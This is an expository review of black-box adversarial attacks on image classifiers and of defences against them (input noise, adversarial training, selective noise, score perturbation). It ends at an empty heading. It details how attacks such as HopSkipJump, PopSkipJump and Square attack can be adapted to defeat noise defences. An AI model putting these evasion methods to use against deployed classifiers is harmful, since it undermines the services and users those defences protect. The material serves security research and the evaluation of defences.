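# Input-noise defences, transfer-based adversarial attacks and the combination with adversarial training

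## Black-box attacks and the two defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a probability for each class in a fixed list. A pixel change too faint for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify the picture.

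Many classifiers run behind an interface that lets users submit an image and see the answer but not the network's parameters. Hiding the model makes an attack harder but does not prevent it, so researchers have proposed defences specifically for this situation. An input-noise defence adds a little random noise to each incoming image, which misleads an attacker who works by studying the answers. Adversarial training takes more computation because the developer trains the network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed an input-noise defence and claimed that, together with other defences, it could protect a hidden model against every type of attack.

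### The perturbation budget

For a classifier f and an image x with true class y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ that f does not assign to y, where the size of the change δ is at most ε. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of δ is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images with each pixel value as a coordinate.

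The choice matters when comparing papers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, so every pixel value may move by up to 16 of its 255 steps. Byun and colleagues mostly use an ℓ2 budget, set to 5.0 for photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving all of them by 16 steps gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 24, nearly five times what Byun and colleagues permit, so success rates under the two budgets are not comparable.

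An attacker who has the model can use gradients to find δ. The loss L(f(x), y) grows as the network does worse on x, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which it grows fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, projects the result back into the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known procedure of this kind. It is a white-box attack because it requires the model's parameters.

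### Where the attacker's information comes from

A black-box attacker cannot see the target model's parameters or compute its gradient. The attacker therefore needs a substitute for the gradient, and black-box attacks differ mainly in where that substitute comes from.

A query-based attacker learns from the target's own answers, sending many slightly different versions of an image and watching how the answer changes. If the interface returns class scores, the attack is score-based. The attacker can then compute a margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others, and look for changes that push it below zero. Some methods estimate the gradient from differences between scores, while others try random changes and keep those that help. If the interface returns only the predicted label, the attack is decision-based. The attacker has no margin to follow, so they start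 from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original for as long as the wrong label holds. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, defines score-based attacks as a search within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and decision-based attacks as an attempt to shrink the change.

The number of queries an attack needs varies enormously. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that an attacker who sees the scores for every class can find many adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries each, provided any wrong class will do. Real interfaces often return scores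 for only the few most likely classes, and Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for that case.

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting image to the target. This works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites several papers which observed that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries. The attacker needs to send only one image but cannot know beforehand whether it will work. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer-based attacks, like known black-box methods in general, carry no guarantee of success.

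Wang and colleagues built adversarial images on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with the plain step-and-repeat method. The images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but another convolutional network, VGG-16, only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. GRA, a refined method of the same family, raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. In 2021, Byun and colleagues justified their focus on query-based attacks partly on the grounds that transfer-based attacks usually succeed less often, a reason that is weaker for methods like GRA.

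The choice of surrogate also matters. Zheng and colleagues observed that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, and an attacker can use an adversarially trained surrogate. Tests with ordinary surrogates may therefore overstate the robustness of an adversarially trained target.

In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses gradients from a surrogate to choose promising directions and the target's outputs to correct them. Suya and colleagues also use the term for attacks that start a query-based search from a transferred image or use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate. Hybrids did best in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, where the leading score-based method (MCG) and the leading decision-based method (CISA) both use a surrogate.

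Sources use the term "black-box" differently. NIST lists score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main classes of black-box evasion and treats transfer under a separate heading. Zheng and colleagues mention a survey that uses "black-box" only for query-based attacks. Byun and colleagues count transfer-based attacks as black-box, so any claim they make about all black-box attacks must also cover transfer-based ones.

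### The two defences

The Small Noise Defense of Byun and colleagues replaces the answer f(x) with

f(x + η), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

For every incoming image, the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value, and returns the network's answer to the noisy image. At σ = 0.01, the larger of the two main settings, the standard deviation is about 2.5 steps on a pixel's 255-step scale. The change takes one line of code and no retraining. Because the noise is new each time, the same image can get different answers, and the small differences between answers that a query-based attacker relies on become unreliable. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) has the same core idea and adds an optional step in which the defender first fine-tunes the network on noisy images so that it tolerates larger noise.

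An input-noise defence adds Gaussian noise to the input to make the attacker's measurements unreliable. It returns a single noisy answer, with no proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise, but it returns the class that is most likely under the noise. For some images, it comes with a proof that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the answer. Byun and colleagues note that such certified methods use σ of 0.25 or more.

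Adversarial training works on the network's parameters, written θ. The developer looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where E is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack: for each training image, find the change within the budget that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on those worst cases with their correct labels. In practice PGD approximates the inner step. NIST credits Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing the method and Madry and colleagues with developing it further, and Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, still call it the gold standard among defences that act at training time.

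Adversarial training requires the developer to fix a norm and a perturbation budget in advance, but its formula does not depend on how an attacker found the perturbation δ, so it should also help against query-based attacks. A stacked defence is an adversarially trained network that also adds random noise to each input.

### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate is the share of test images for which the attack finds a misclassified image within its budgets. A query-based attacker has a perturbation budget and a query budget, which limits the number of queries it may send to the target. Byun and colleagues allow up to 10,000 queries per image in their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and up to 20,000 on ImageNet. Some papers report the failure rate instead; *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gives it together with the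 average number of queries. A transfer-based attack has no query budget, and its success rate is the share of submitted images that the target misclassifies.

The usual formula for attack success counts an image as a success even if the target misclassified it before the attack, so a network that makes many ordinary mistakes looks easier to attack than it is. Byun and colleagues therefore also report some of their results with such images excluded.

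The drawbacks of the two defences differ most in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Byun and colleagues report 76.13% for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 75.47% with noise at σ = 0.01. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reaches 57.9%. The noise therefore lowers accuracy by less than a point, and adversarial training lowers it by about eighteen. The loss from noise stays small only when the noise is small. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network reaches 91.34% without noise, 90.57% at σ = 0.01 and 87.56% at σ = 0.02.

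### The claim and its premises

Byun and colleagues do not expect their noise to be effective against transfer-based attacks, because it interferes with gradient estimation and local search, and a transfer-based attacker does neither on the target. They call the noise complementary to defences against transfer, and conclude that the combination can achieve "strong defense ability against all types of black-box attacks". Their evidence is an experiment with one hybrid attack, run against a stacked defence and others.

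The wording leaves much unspecified. Earlier in the same passage, they say only that the combination can work well against "general black-box attacks", provided the parameters stay secret, and they never specify how low the success rate must fall before a defence counts as strong. They cite ensemble adversarial training and a method that trains "orthogonal" models as suitable transfer defences for the combination, but the one they tested was plain adversarial training with PGD.

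They do not lay the argument out step by step, but the conclusion needs something like these four premises:

- Input noise blocks what an attacker learns from the target's answers.
- Adversarial training blocks what an attacker carries over from surrogate models.
- There is no third source of information.
- The layers do not weaken each other.

They spend most of their paper defending the premise about answers. They support the premise about surrogates with citations and the hybrid experiment, but they do not test a purely transfer-based attack.

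The unstated assumption that there is no third source is less obvious than it looks. The survey by Suya and colleagues mostly supports it, because attackers who start from their own data generally use it to train a surrogate or some other helper model. But the survey also includes one method that produces adversarial examples by manipulating the frequencies in an image, with no queries and no pretrained model. NIST describes a cruder case, in which people got phishing pages past a commercial image-based detector by cropping, masking or blurring the pictures. Requiring a small perturbation budget can rule out such tricks, but then "all types" covers less than a reader might suppose.

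Zimmer and Karame give a reason not to assume that layering defences adds their protection together. They varied ordinary training settings and found that a lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer-based attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. They attribute this to smoothness, meaning how gradually the loss changes as the input changes. A smooth network forces a query-based attacker to make larger changes, but it also resembles the surrogates, which tend to be smooth, so images built on them transfer to it more easily. They did not test input noise, but their result means that the same adjustment can improve robustness to one kind of attack and reduce it to another.

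## How input noise misleads attacks that learn from answers

The premise about answers has the most evidence of the four. How much the noise disrupts an attack depends on how the attack compares one answer with another.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attacker tries to push the margin, written ℓ(x) here, below zero. To learn how ℓ changes around the current image, the attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a short distance μ along it, and computes

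g = u · [ℓ(x + μu) − ℓ(x)] / μ.

This is a finite-difference estimate. The average of g over many random directions approximates the gradient of the margin, and the attacker steps in the opposite direction. Bandit-TD, an attack of this kind, needs fewer queries because it assumes that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and from one pixel to its neighbour.

Against an input-noise defence, the attacker computes

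g = u · [ℓ(x + μu + η₁) − ℓ(x + η₂)] / μ,

where η₁ and η₂ are separate draws of noise. Without noise, a shorter step gives a more accurate slope. With noise, the true difference in the brackets shrinks along with μ while the error from η₁ and η₂ stays the same size, so dividing by a small μ magnifies the error.

Byun and colleagues measured that error by passing each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a network 100 times at σ = 0.01. The margin varied with an average standard deviation of 0.04. An attacker judges a probing step by the difference between two noisy readings, which has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or 0.0566. If the step changes the true margin by 0.005, the standard deviation is about eleven times that change. If the errors are also roughly normal, the difference has the wrong sign about 46% of the time.

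The attacker can repeat the pair of queries and average the results. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it from 0.0566 to the size of the signal, 0.005, takes (0.0566/0.005)², or about 128 pairs. The average still has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Each comparison then uses 256 queries, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers 39 comparisons.

### Random search

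Some score-based attacks do not estimate the gradient. SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set, tries a small step each way, and keeps a step that lowers the probability of the true class. Square attack changes a randomly placed square patch of pixels and keeps the change if the margin falls. These attacks need only the sign of ℓ(x + μu) − ℓ(x). Noise misleads them by flipping that sign, so that the attacker keeps a change that hinders the attack or discards one that helps it.

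A search with a 46% error rate still makes progress on average. If useful and harmful steps are equally common and equally large, it progresses at about 7% of its noise-free pace, which is often too slow to succeed within the query budget.

### Searching along the decision boundary

A decision-based attacker sees only labels and has to work close to the boundary, where the label changes. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack of this type, repeats three steps:

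- It runs a binary search along the line between a misclassified image and the original, to find the point where the label changes.
- It sends many slightly altered copies of that boundary point and adds up the alterations, with a plus sign where the true label came back and a minus sign where it did not. The sum approximates the direction that leads straight across the boundary.
- It takes a step in the direction that leads away from the true class, and then starts again from there.

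Noise affects both the binary search and the sum. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) explain that a single wrong answer during the binary search can leave the attacker far from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The sum is less sensitive to noise, but it needs more copies to reach the same accuracy.

Noise most easily changes the labels of images near the decision boundary. Byun and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but about 25% of the images that four decision-based attacks sent. This difference explains how the defence can have little effect on ordinary users. Noise at this level has an ℓ2 length of about 0.55, more than half the attacker's perturbation budget of 1.0 on that dataset, but it rarely changes a clean image's label because its direction is random.

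### The ratio of noise to step

The defender's noise and the attacker's step both change the margin through the same network, so where the network is steep, a given amount of either changes it a lot. How much the noise misleads the attack therefore depends on its size relative to the step, σ/μ. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* proves theorems based on this idea for score-based attacks. The theorems assume that the margin is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the image by some distance changes the margin by at most L times that distance.

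Theorem 1 in that paper covers gradient estimation. After Q steps, the average squared gradient along the attacker's path is at most

2 L^(5/2) R^(1/2) d^(3/2) γ / [(Q + 1)ε]^(1/2), with γ = σ/μ + √2/2,

where R is the ℓ2 perturbation budget, d is the number of pixel values and ε is a tolerance for the gap between the margin and a smoothed version of it. The gradient here belongs to that smoothed version. A small gradient means that the attack has converged, and the number of queries needed to guarantee a given level of convergence grows with γ². Theorem 3 covers random search. If a step changes the true margin by h, the probability that the noisy comparison has the wrong sign is at most

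2Lσ√d / |h|.

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on how badly the attack can converge, and Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on how often the attacker can be wrong. A defender would want lower bounds, since neither theorem guarantees a minimum slowdown. Theorem 3 is also loose. A step in a random normal direction has a length of about μ√d, so |h| is at most roughly Lμ√d and the bound is at least about 2σ/μ. Once the noise scale σ reaches half the step scale μ, the bound is at least about 1 and no longer restricts the error probability.

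If the margin is linear around the image, the probability of a wrong sign is arctan(√2 σ/μ)/π, and a gradient estimate needs 1 + 2(σ/μ)² times as many random directions to be as accurate as it would be without noise. The table compares these figures with the increase in queries that Theorem 1 allows for.

| σ/μ | Wrong sign, linear case | Extra directions, linear case | Extra queries, Theorem 1 bound |
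|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.02 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 30% | 3 times | 5.8 times |
| 10 | 48% | 201 times | 229 times |

In the linear case, the bound follows the noise's actual effect on the attack reasonably well at high ratios. The ratio is a sound guide to how much the noise hinders the attack, even though the theorems don't guarantee the defender any protection. The attacker chooses μ, so an obvious response is to adjust it and change the ratio.

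### Small Noise Defense on ImageNet

Byun and colleagues ran six attacks against a ResNet-50, using 250 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. At 20,000 queries, mean attack success was 87.9% without a defence and 10.0% with noise at σ = 0.01, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Noise at σ = 0.001 reduced mean success to 29.5%, but its effect varied widely between attacks. The last column of the table gives the average ℓ2 distance between the original image and the attacker's image when the queries ran out, first without a defence and then with σ = 0.01.

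| Attack | Type | Success, no defence | Success, σ = 0.001 | Success, σ = 0.01 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | decision-based | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 2.4 → 87.9 |
| HopSkipJump | decision-based | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 1.3 → 22.9 |
| GeoDA | decision-based | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 4.1 → 32.6 |
| SimBA | score-based, random search | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% | 4.0 → 0.6 |
| SimBA-DCT | score-based, random search | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% | 3.1 → 0.6 |
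| Bandit-TD | score-based, gradient estimate | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 4.7 → 4.7 |

The distances fit the mechanisms well. The decision-based attacks are designed to move closer to the original image, but under noise they move away from it. SimBA and SimBA-DCT hardly move, probably because one lucky reading sets a low score that few later steps can beat. Bandit-TD moves as far as it does without noise and ends up near the edge of its budget, but mostly in useless directions.

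These are good results, but they come from attacks that were mostly not adapted to noise. Byun and colleagues used published implementations with settings at or near their defaults. They considered an attacker who takes larger probing steps but dismissed the idea, arguing that larger steps themselves make the gradient estimate worse.

### Larger steps

That objection is correct for long steps, because the margin curves and the difference between its values at the two ends becomes a poorer guide to the slope at the start. But steps of intermediate length can still work. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports that NES, another gradient-estimating attack, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when its step matched the noise, with σ = μ = 0.01. The paper concludes that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated the effect of small noise. Longer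 steps did make attacks fail more often on ImageNet, where lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%.

The same paper tests an attacker who tunes the step size and may repeat queries. Against a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.02, seven score-based attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 92% without noise. Square attack still succeeded on about 90% of images. The noise was twice as strong as in the main test by Byun and colleagues, but it reduced attack success by much less. Tuning alone does not explain this gap, because the two tests used different sets of attacks and most of the seven had an ℓ∞ budget.

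Fine-tuning the network on noisy images let the defender raise σ to 0.05, though clean accuracy fell from 74.90% to 71.15%. The mean attack success rate then fell to about 49%, but Square attack still reached 85%. The same defence helped more on CIFAR-10, where it cut Square attack's success rate from 88% with the smaller noise to 62%.

Square attack also did well in a later, independent test. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, included input noise at σ = 0.01 as a baseline and allowed only 1,000 queries per image. Against this noise, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square attack succeeded on 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. But with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the noise cut its success rate from 87.8% to 24.9%.

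The size of the noise relative to the attack's steps probably explains much of that difference. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 2.8, so an attack that alters whole patches can make changes that are large compared with the noise. Byun and colleagues used ℓ2 budgets for their main tests and did not include Square attack, so their mean of 10.0% is a poor estimate of what a well-chosen attack would achieve.

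### Averaging attacks

An attacker who keeps the small steps can still reduce the noise by querying the same input many times and averaging the answers. Byun and colleagues argue that this has a limit. Because the network f is nonlinear, the average of f(x + η) over the noise η differs from f(x), however many queries the attacker makes. Their example is F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared pixel values. At x = 0 the true value is 0, but the average under noise is dσ², or about 15 for an ImageNet-sized input at σ = 0.01.

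The example is weaker than it looks because the average of F(x + η) is xᵀx + dσ² at every x. The offset dσ² is therefore the same for both images in a comparison and cancels when the attacker subtracts. The other example, a single rectified linear unit, has an error that varies with x, but only near the kink where the unit switches on. A more basic problem is that the attacker has to fool the noisy network, and the average answer under noise describes that network better than f(x) does.

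Theorem 2 of *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* similarly suggests that repeating queries helps the attacker only up to a point. If the attacker repeats each comparison M times, one part of the convergence bound shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but another part, of order σ⁴d³/μ², remains however large M becomes. This too is an upper bound, so the attacker might still do better than the theorem guarantees.

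Byun and colleagues tested averaging with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01. The attacker sent each query T times and took the most frequent label.

| Total queries | No repetition | Best result with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (T = 5) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (T = 5) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (T = 10) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (T = 20) |

They emphasise that averaging does worse for the same number of queries, which is true at 10,000. With averaging and 200,000 queries, success rises from 22.7% to 46.6%, with no sign of levelling off. That is still far below the 89.2% that HopSkipJump reaches on the undefended network with 10,000 queries. The twentyfold increase in queries is real protection for a service that charges for them or limits them.

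They also counted how often noise changed the label of the images the attacker sent. That share rose from 19% to 41% as T increased, and they take this as further evidence that averaging cannot recover the true answers. But the attack's success also rose over the same range, and it is at least as plausible that labels changed more often because a more successful attack spends more of its time close to the boundary, where labels change easily.

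With ten repetitions and ten times the queries, averaging also raised the success rate of Boundary Attack, an older decision-based method, from 20.0% to 32.9%. It made almost no difference to Sign-OPT, GeoDA and SimBA-DCT, and Bandit-TD's success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.2%.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports less reassuring results. With a fixed total of 10,000 queries and σ = 0.02, repeating each query ten times and averaging the answers cut the failure rate of Square attack from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. Bandit and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, also improved on both datasets. NES improved slightly on CIFAR-10 but did slightly worse on ImageNet, because repeating queries left it with fewer steps. Whether averaging helps when the number of queries is fixed therefore depends on the attack,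 but some of the strongest attacks do benefit.

A defender can also accidentally average out the noise for the attacker. The same paper points out that randomized smoothing, which returns a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a query-based attacker less noisy answers than a single noisy copy would.

### An attack designed for noisy answers

Repeating every query equally often is wasteful, because some answers matter more than others and some regions are noisier. PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump that decides how many queries to spend as it goes along. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replace the binary search with a statistical one. They assume that the probability of getting the true label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images:

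p(t) = e + (1 − 2e) · S(s(t − z)),

where t is the position on the line, S is the sigmoid function, z is the location of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve and e is the background rate of wrong answers. The attacker starts with no opinion about z, s and e, queries the point whose answer would be most informative, updates all three estimates, and repeats. The search stops when further queries would no longer save at least as many in the next stage.

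The estimates of s and e then determine how many altered copies the attacker needs in order to find the direction across the boundary. If C is the desired accuracy, measured as the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction, the number is

n ≈ [C² / (1 − C²)] · (d − 1) / α²,

where α measures how much one answer reveals about the direction. It shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2e. An error rate of 10% therefore multiplies n by 1/0.8², or about 1.6, which is a modest price. Input noise also blurs the boundary and lowers s, which raises the price further. When the noise disappears, the method reduces to ordinary HopSkipJump.

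Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and PopSkipJump on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by the median size of the perturbation each needed. Both needed 0.006 when the answers were exact. PopSkipJump still needed 0.006 when 5% or 10% of the labels were random, while HopSkipJump needed 0.022 and 0.036 respectively. Taking a majority vote over three repetitions reduced HopSkipJump's figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but it then made more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. The researchers also ran PopSkipJump against several randomised defences, including Gaussian noise on the input, and concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks.

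That conclusion holds for an attacker who can keep making queries. PopSkipJump preserves the quality of its result by using more queries as the noise grows, so a cap on queries should restore some of the protection. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 3. The attack failed on 53% of images at σ = 0.02 and on 71% at σ = 0.05, while clean accuracy fell from 95% without noise to 94% and 82% respectively. At σ = 0.07, accuracy fell to 65% and the attack failed less often, on 60% of images. Noise therefore offers little protection against this attack unless it is large enough to reduce accuracy substantially.

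### Later defences that disturb the feedback

#### Noise for uncertain inputs only

Zimmer and colleagues tried to avoid that drawback by running the defence only when it is likely to matter. Their classifier first computes its answer without noise. If the highest probability is at least a threshold τ, it returns that answer; otherwise it runs the defence. Decision-based attackers have to query points at a decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal probability and so neither can exceed one half, whereas a well-trained network is confident about most ordinary images.

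With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered from 82% to 94%, but the failure rate of PopSkipJump dropped from 71% to 59%. In a fairer comparison, with clean accuracy held at 94%, the failure rate was 53% with noise on every input and 62% with the best selective version, a gain of nine images out of the 100 tested. The ImageNet results reveal little about the defence's effect on PopSkipJump, because the attack failed on 97% of images even with the defence off.

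The method also works with random transformations. Zimmer and colleagues cropped images at random and stretched them back to their original size. When they did this to every CIFAR-10 input, PopSkipJump failed on only 33% to 49% of images, depending on the crop size. Selective cropping kept more of the clean accuracy. Random resizing and padding, an older transformation, was a baseline in Byun and colleagues' ImageNet test. It reduced mean attack success to 22.5%, with a clean accuracy of 74.26%. Noise at σ = 0.01 reduced attack success further and kept slightly more clean accuracy.

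Neither group measured purely transfer-based attacks. Zimmer and colleagues used two decision-based attacks, PopSkipJump and SurFree. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* explicitly excludes transfer attacks, on the grounds that surrogates usually require the target's training set, which an attacker would struggle to obtain. It suggests combining its noise with a transfer defence as future work.

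#### Changing the scores and keeping the label

Other defences alter the scores that the interface returns, not the image. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the network's logits, the raw values that it converts into probabilities, by a new random factor for every query. The order of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change, but the margin varies from one query to the next. Dashtbani et al. state that the defence is not effective against decision-based attacks, which do not use the scores. They tested it only against six score-based attacks, so their results provide no evidence on transfer.

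AAA, a rival to input-noise defences, reshapes the scores so that the margin appears to rise where it really falls. AAA is deterministic, and its distortion follows a regular wave. The Pendulum attack broke AAA by exploiting this regularity. It reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps, and it improved attack success by more than 35%.

Random scores can even help an attacker. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to fool traffic-sign classifiers by changing up to 32 pixels, one at a time. In one condition, the classifier returned its true confidence in the predicted class and random values for all the others. The agent did up to 20% better in this condition than in the others for some classes of sign, but the effect was inconsistent across the three networks. Overall success was about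 the same whether the agent received every score or only the label, at roughly 74%, 73% and 83% for the three networks. This is a narrow test of noise, because the most useful score stayed exact and no noise was added to the input.

#### Gradient confusion

A newer defence drops randomness altogether. Javeri and colleagues reason that an attacker can average away random errors but cannot average away a consistent one. Their Gradient Confusion Defense computes how the network's logits respond to each pixel, works out which direction would genuinely lower the margin, and then looks for a set of probabilities that would make the attacker's estimate point elsewhere. In symbols, it chooses returned scores with margin ℓ̃ so as to minimise the inner product

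⟨∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ̃(x)⟩,

subject to a limit on the total change in the probabilities, and it always keeps the top class on top. An exact solution is out of reach because the scores appear on both sides of the problem, so the method uses an approximation that assumes the altered logits are close to the true ones.

Unlike the theorems for random noise, their theory gives a lower bound on the attacker's errors. For a random search with very small steps, the probability of a wrong sign is at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the one the scores imply. For longer steps, the bound is reduced by a correction that grows with the step size and the number of pixels. Along the path of Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle stayed around 25° to 28°. That corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, much lower than the 46% in the earlier example with noise, but repeating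 the query does not remove these errors.

With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of Square attack under an ℓ∞ budget from 99.4% to 30.7%. Input noise at σ = 0.01 reduced it to 80.5%. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, success fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. The defence does not reduce clean accuracy, but it distorts the reported probabilities about five times as much as the input noise and makes each answer take around 15% longer.

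Javeri and colleagues also tested two variants of Square attack against the transformer. It succeeded 24.0% of the time with averaging and 30.1% with the Pendulum method, compared with 33.8% for the unmodified attack, so neither variant helped the attacker. An attack designed specifically for gradient confusion might do better, and an attacker can always ignore the scores and use a decision-based method. All four attacks they evaluated are score-based. They did not test transfer attacks, and because the defence never changes the predicted label, an image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one.

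## Why a transferred example survives the noise

A transfer-based attacker estimates nothing from the target's outputs, so input noise can't disrupt how the adversarial example is made. Whether the target misclassifies the finished image depends mainly on how similar its mistakes are to the surrogate's, and a little noise at inference hardly changes this similarity.

### Why different networks make the same mistakes

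Szegedy and colleagues first examined transfer in 2013, using networks that read handwritten digits. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that an adversarial perturbation works by lining up with a model's weights. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one should harm the others.

This explanation did not hold for larger networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients at the same image were almost perpendicular. But their decision boundaries matched well. For one photograph, the researchers plotted each network's labels across a plane, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other along a random direction. Each network classified the photograph correctly only in a central region, and the edges of these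 regions nearly coincided. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

The two findings are compatible because an image has many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 is close to zero but still far above chance. The perturbations that transferred well from a single network in these tests had an ℓ2 length of about 35 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. At a cosine of 0.05, such a perturbation moves the image 1.75 in the direction that most harms the second network. That could well be enough to cause a misclassification, since HopSkipJump found misclassified images at an average distance of 1.3 from the originals on an undefended ResNet-50.

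Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close different models' decision boundaries are to each other. They moved MNIST digits towards an adversarial example, towards a digit of another class and towards a random image. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the starting digit in all three directions. This held even between a neural network and a simple logistic regression. An attack that goes somewhat beyond the first model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the second model's as well.

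They also counted how many independent directions an attacker could use. For a pair of fully connected networks, they found on average 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the first network, of which 25 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first network, and only two of those also fooled the second.

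Several researchers have tried to explain the nearby boundaries by what networks learn from their data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, the same perturbation disturbs both. In its survey of explanations, *RobustBlack* (2024) adds that similar gradient directions and a smooth loss favour transfer.

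In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) note that a network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so an attacker can push on one concept to move another. To test whether shared overlaps explain transfer, the researchers trained small networks on artificial data. When inputs for different classes were unrelated, networks with different random seeds arranged the concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a correlation pattern covered all the classes, every network learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

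That experiment isolates a cause well, but only in toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlap patterns in vision transformers trained on real images, but did not measure transfer between those models. They claim that overlapping concepts are sufficient for adversarial examples, not that they are necessary.

Other evidence indicates that transfer depends on what the two models have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared backbone network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer widely because they target visual features that most networks use. However, Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear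 and quadratic models, even though both kinds were accurate and easy to attack directly.

### What the noise can still change

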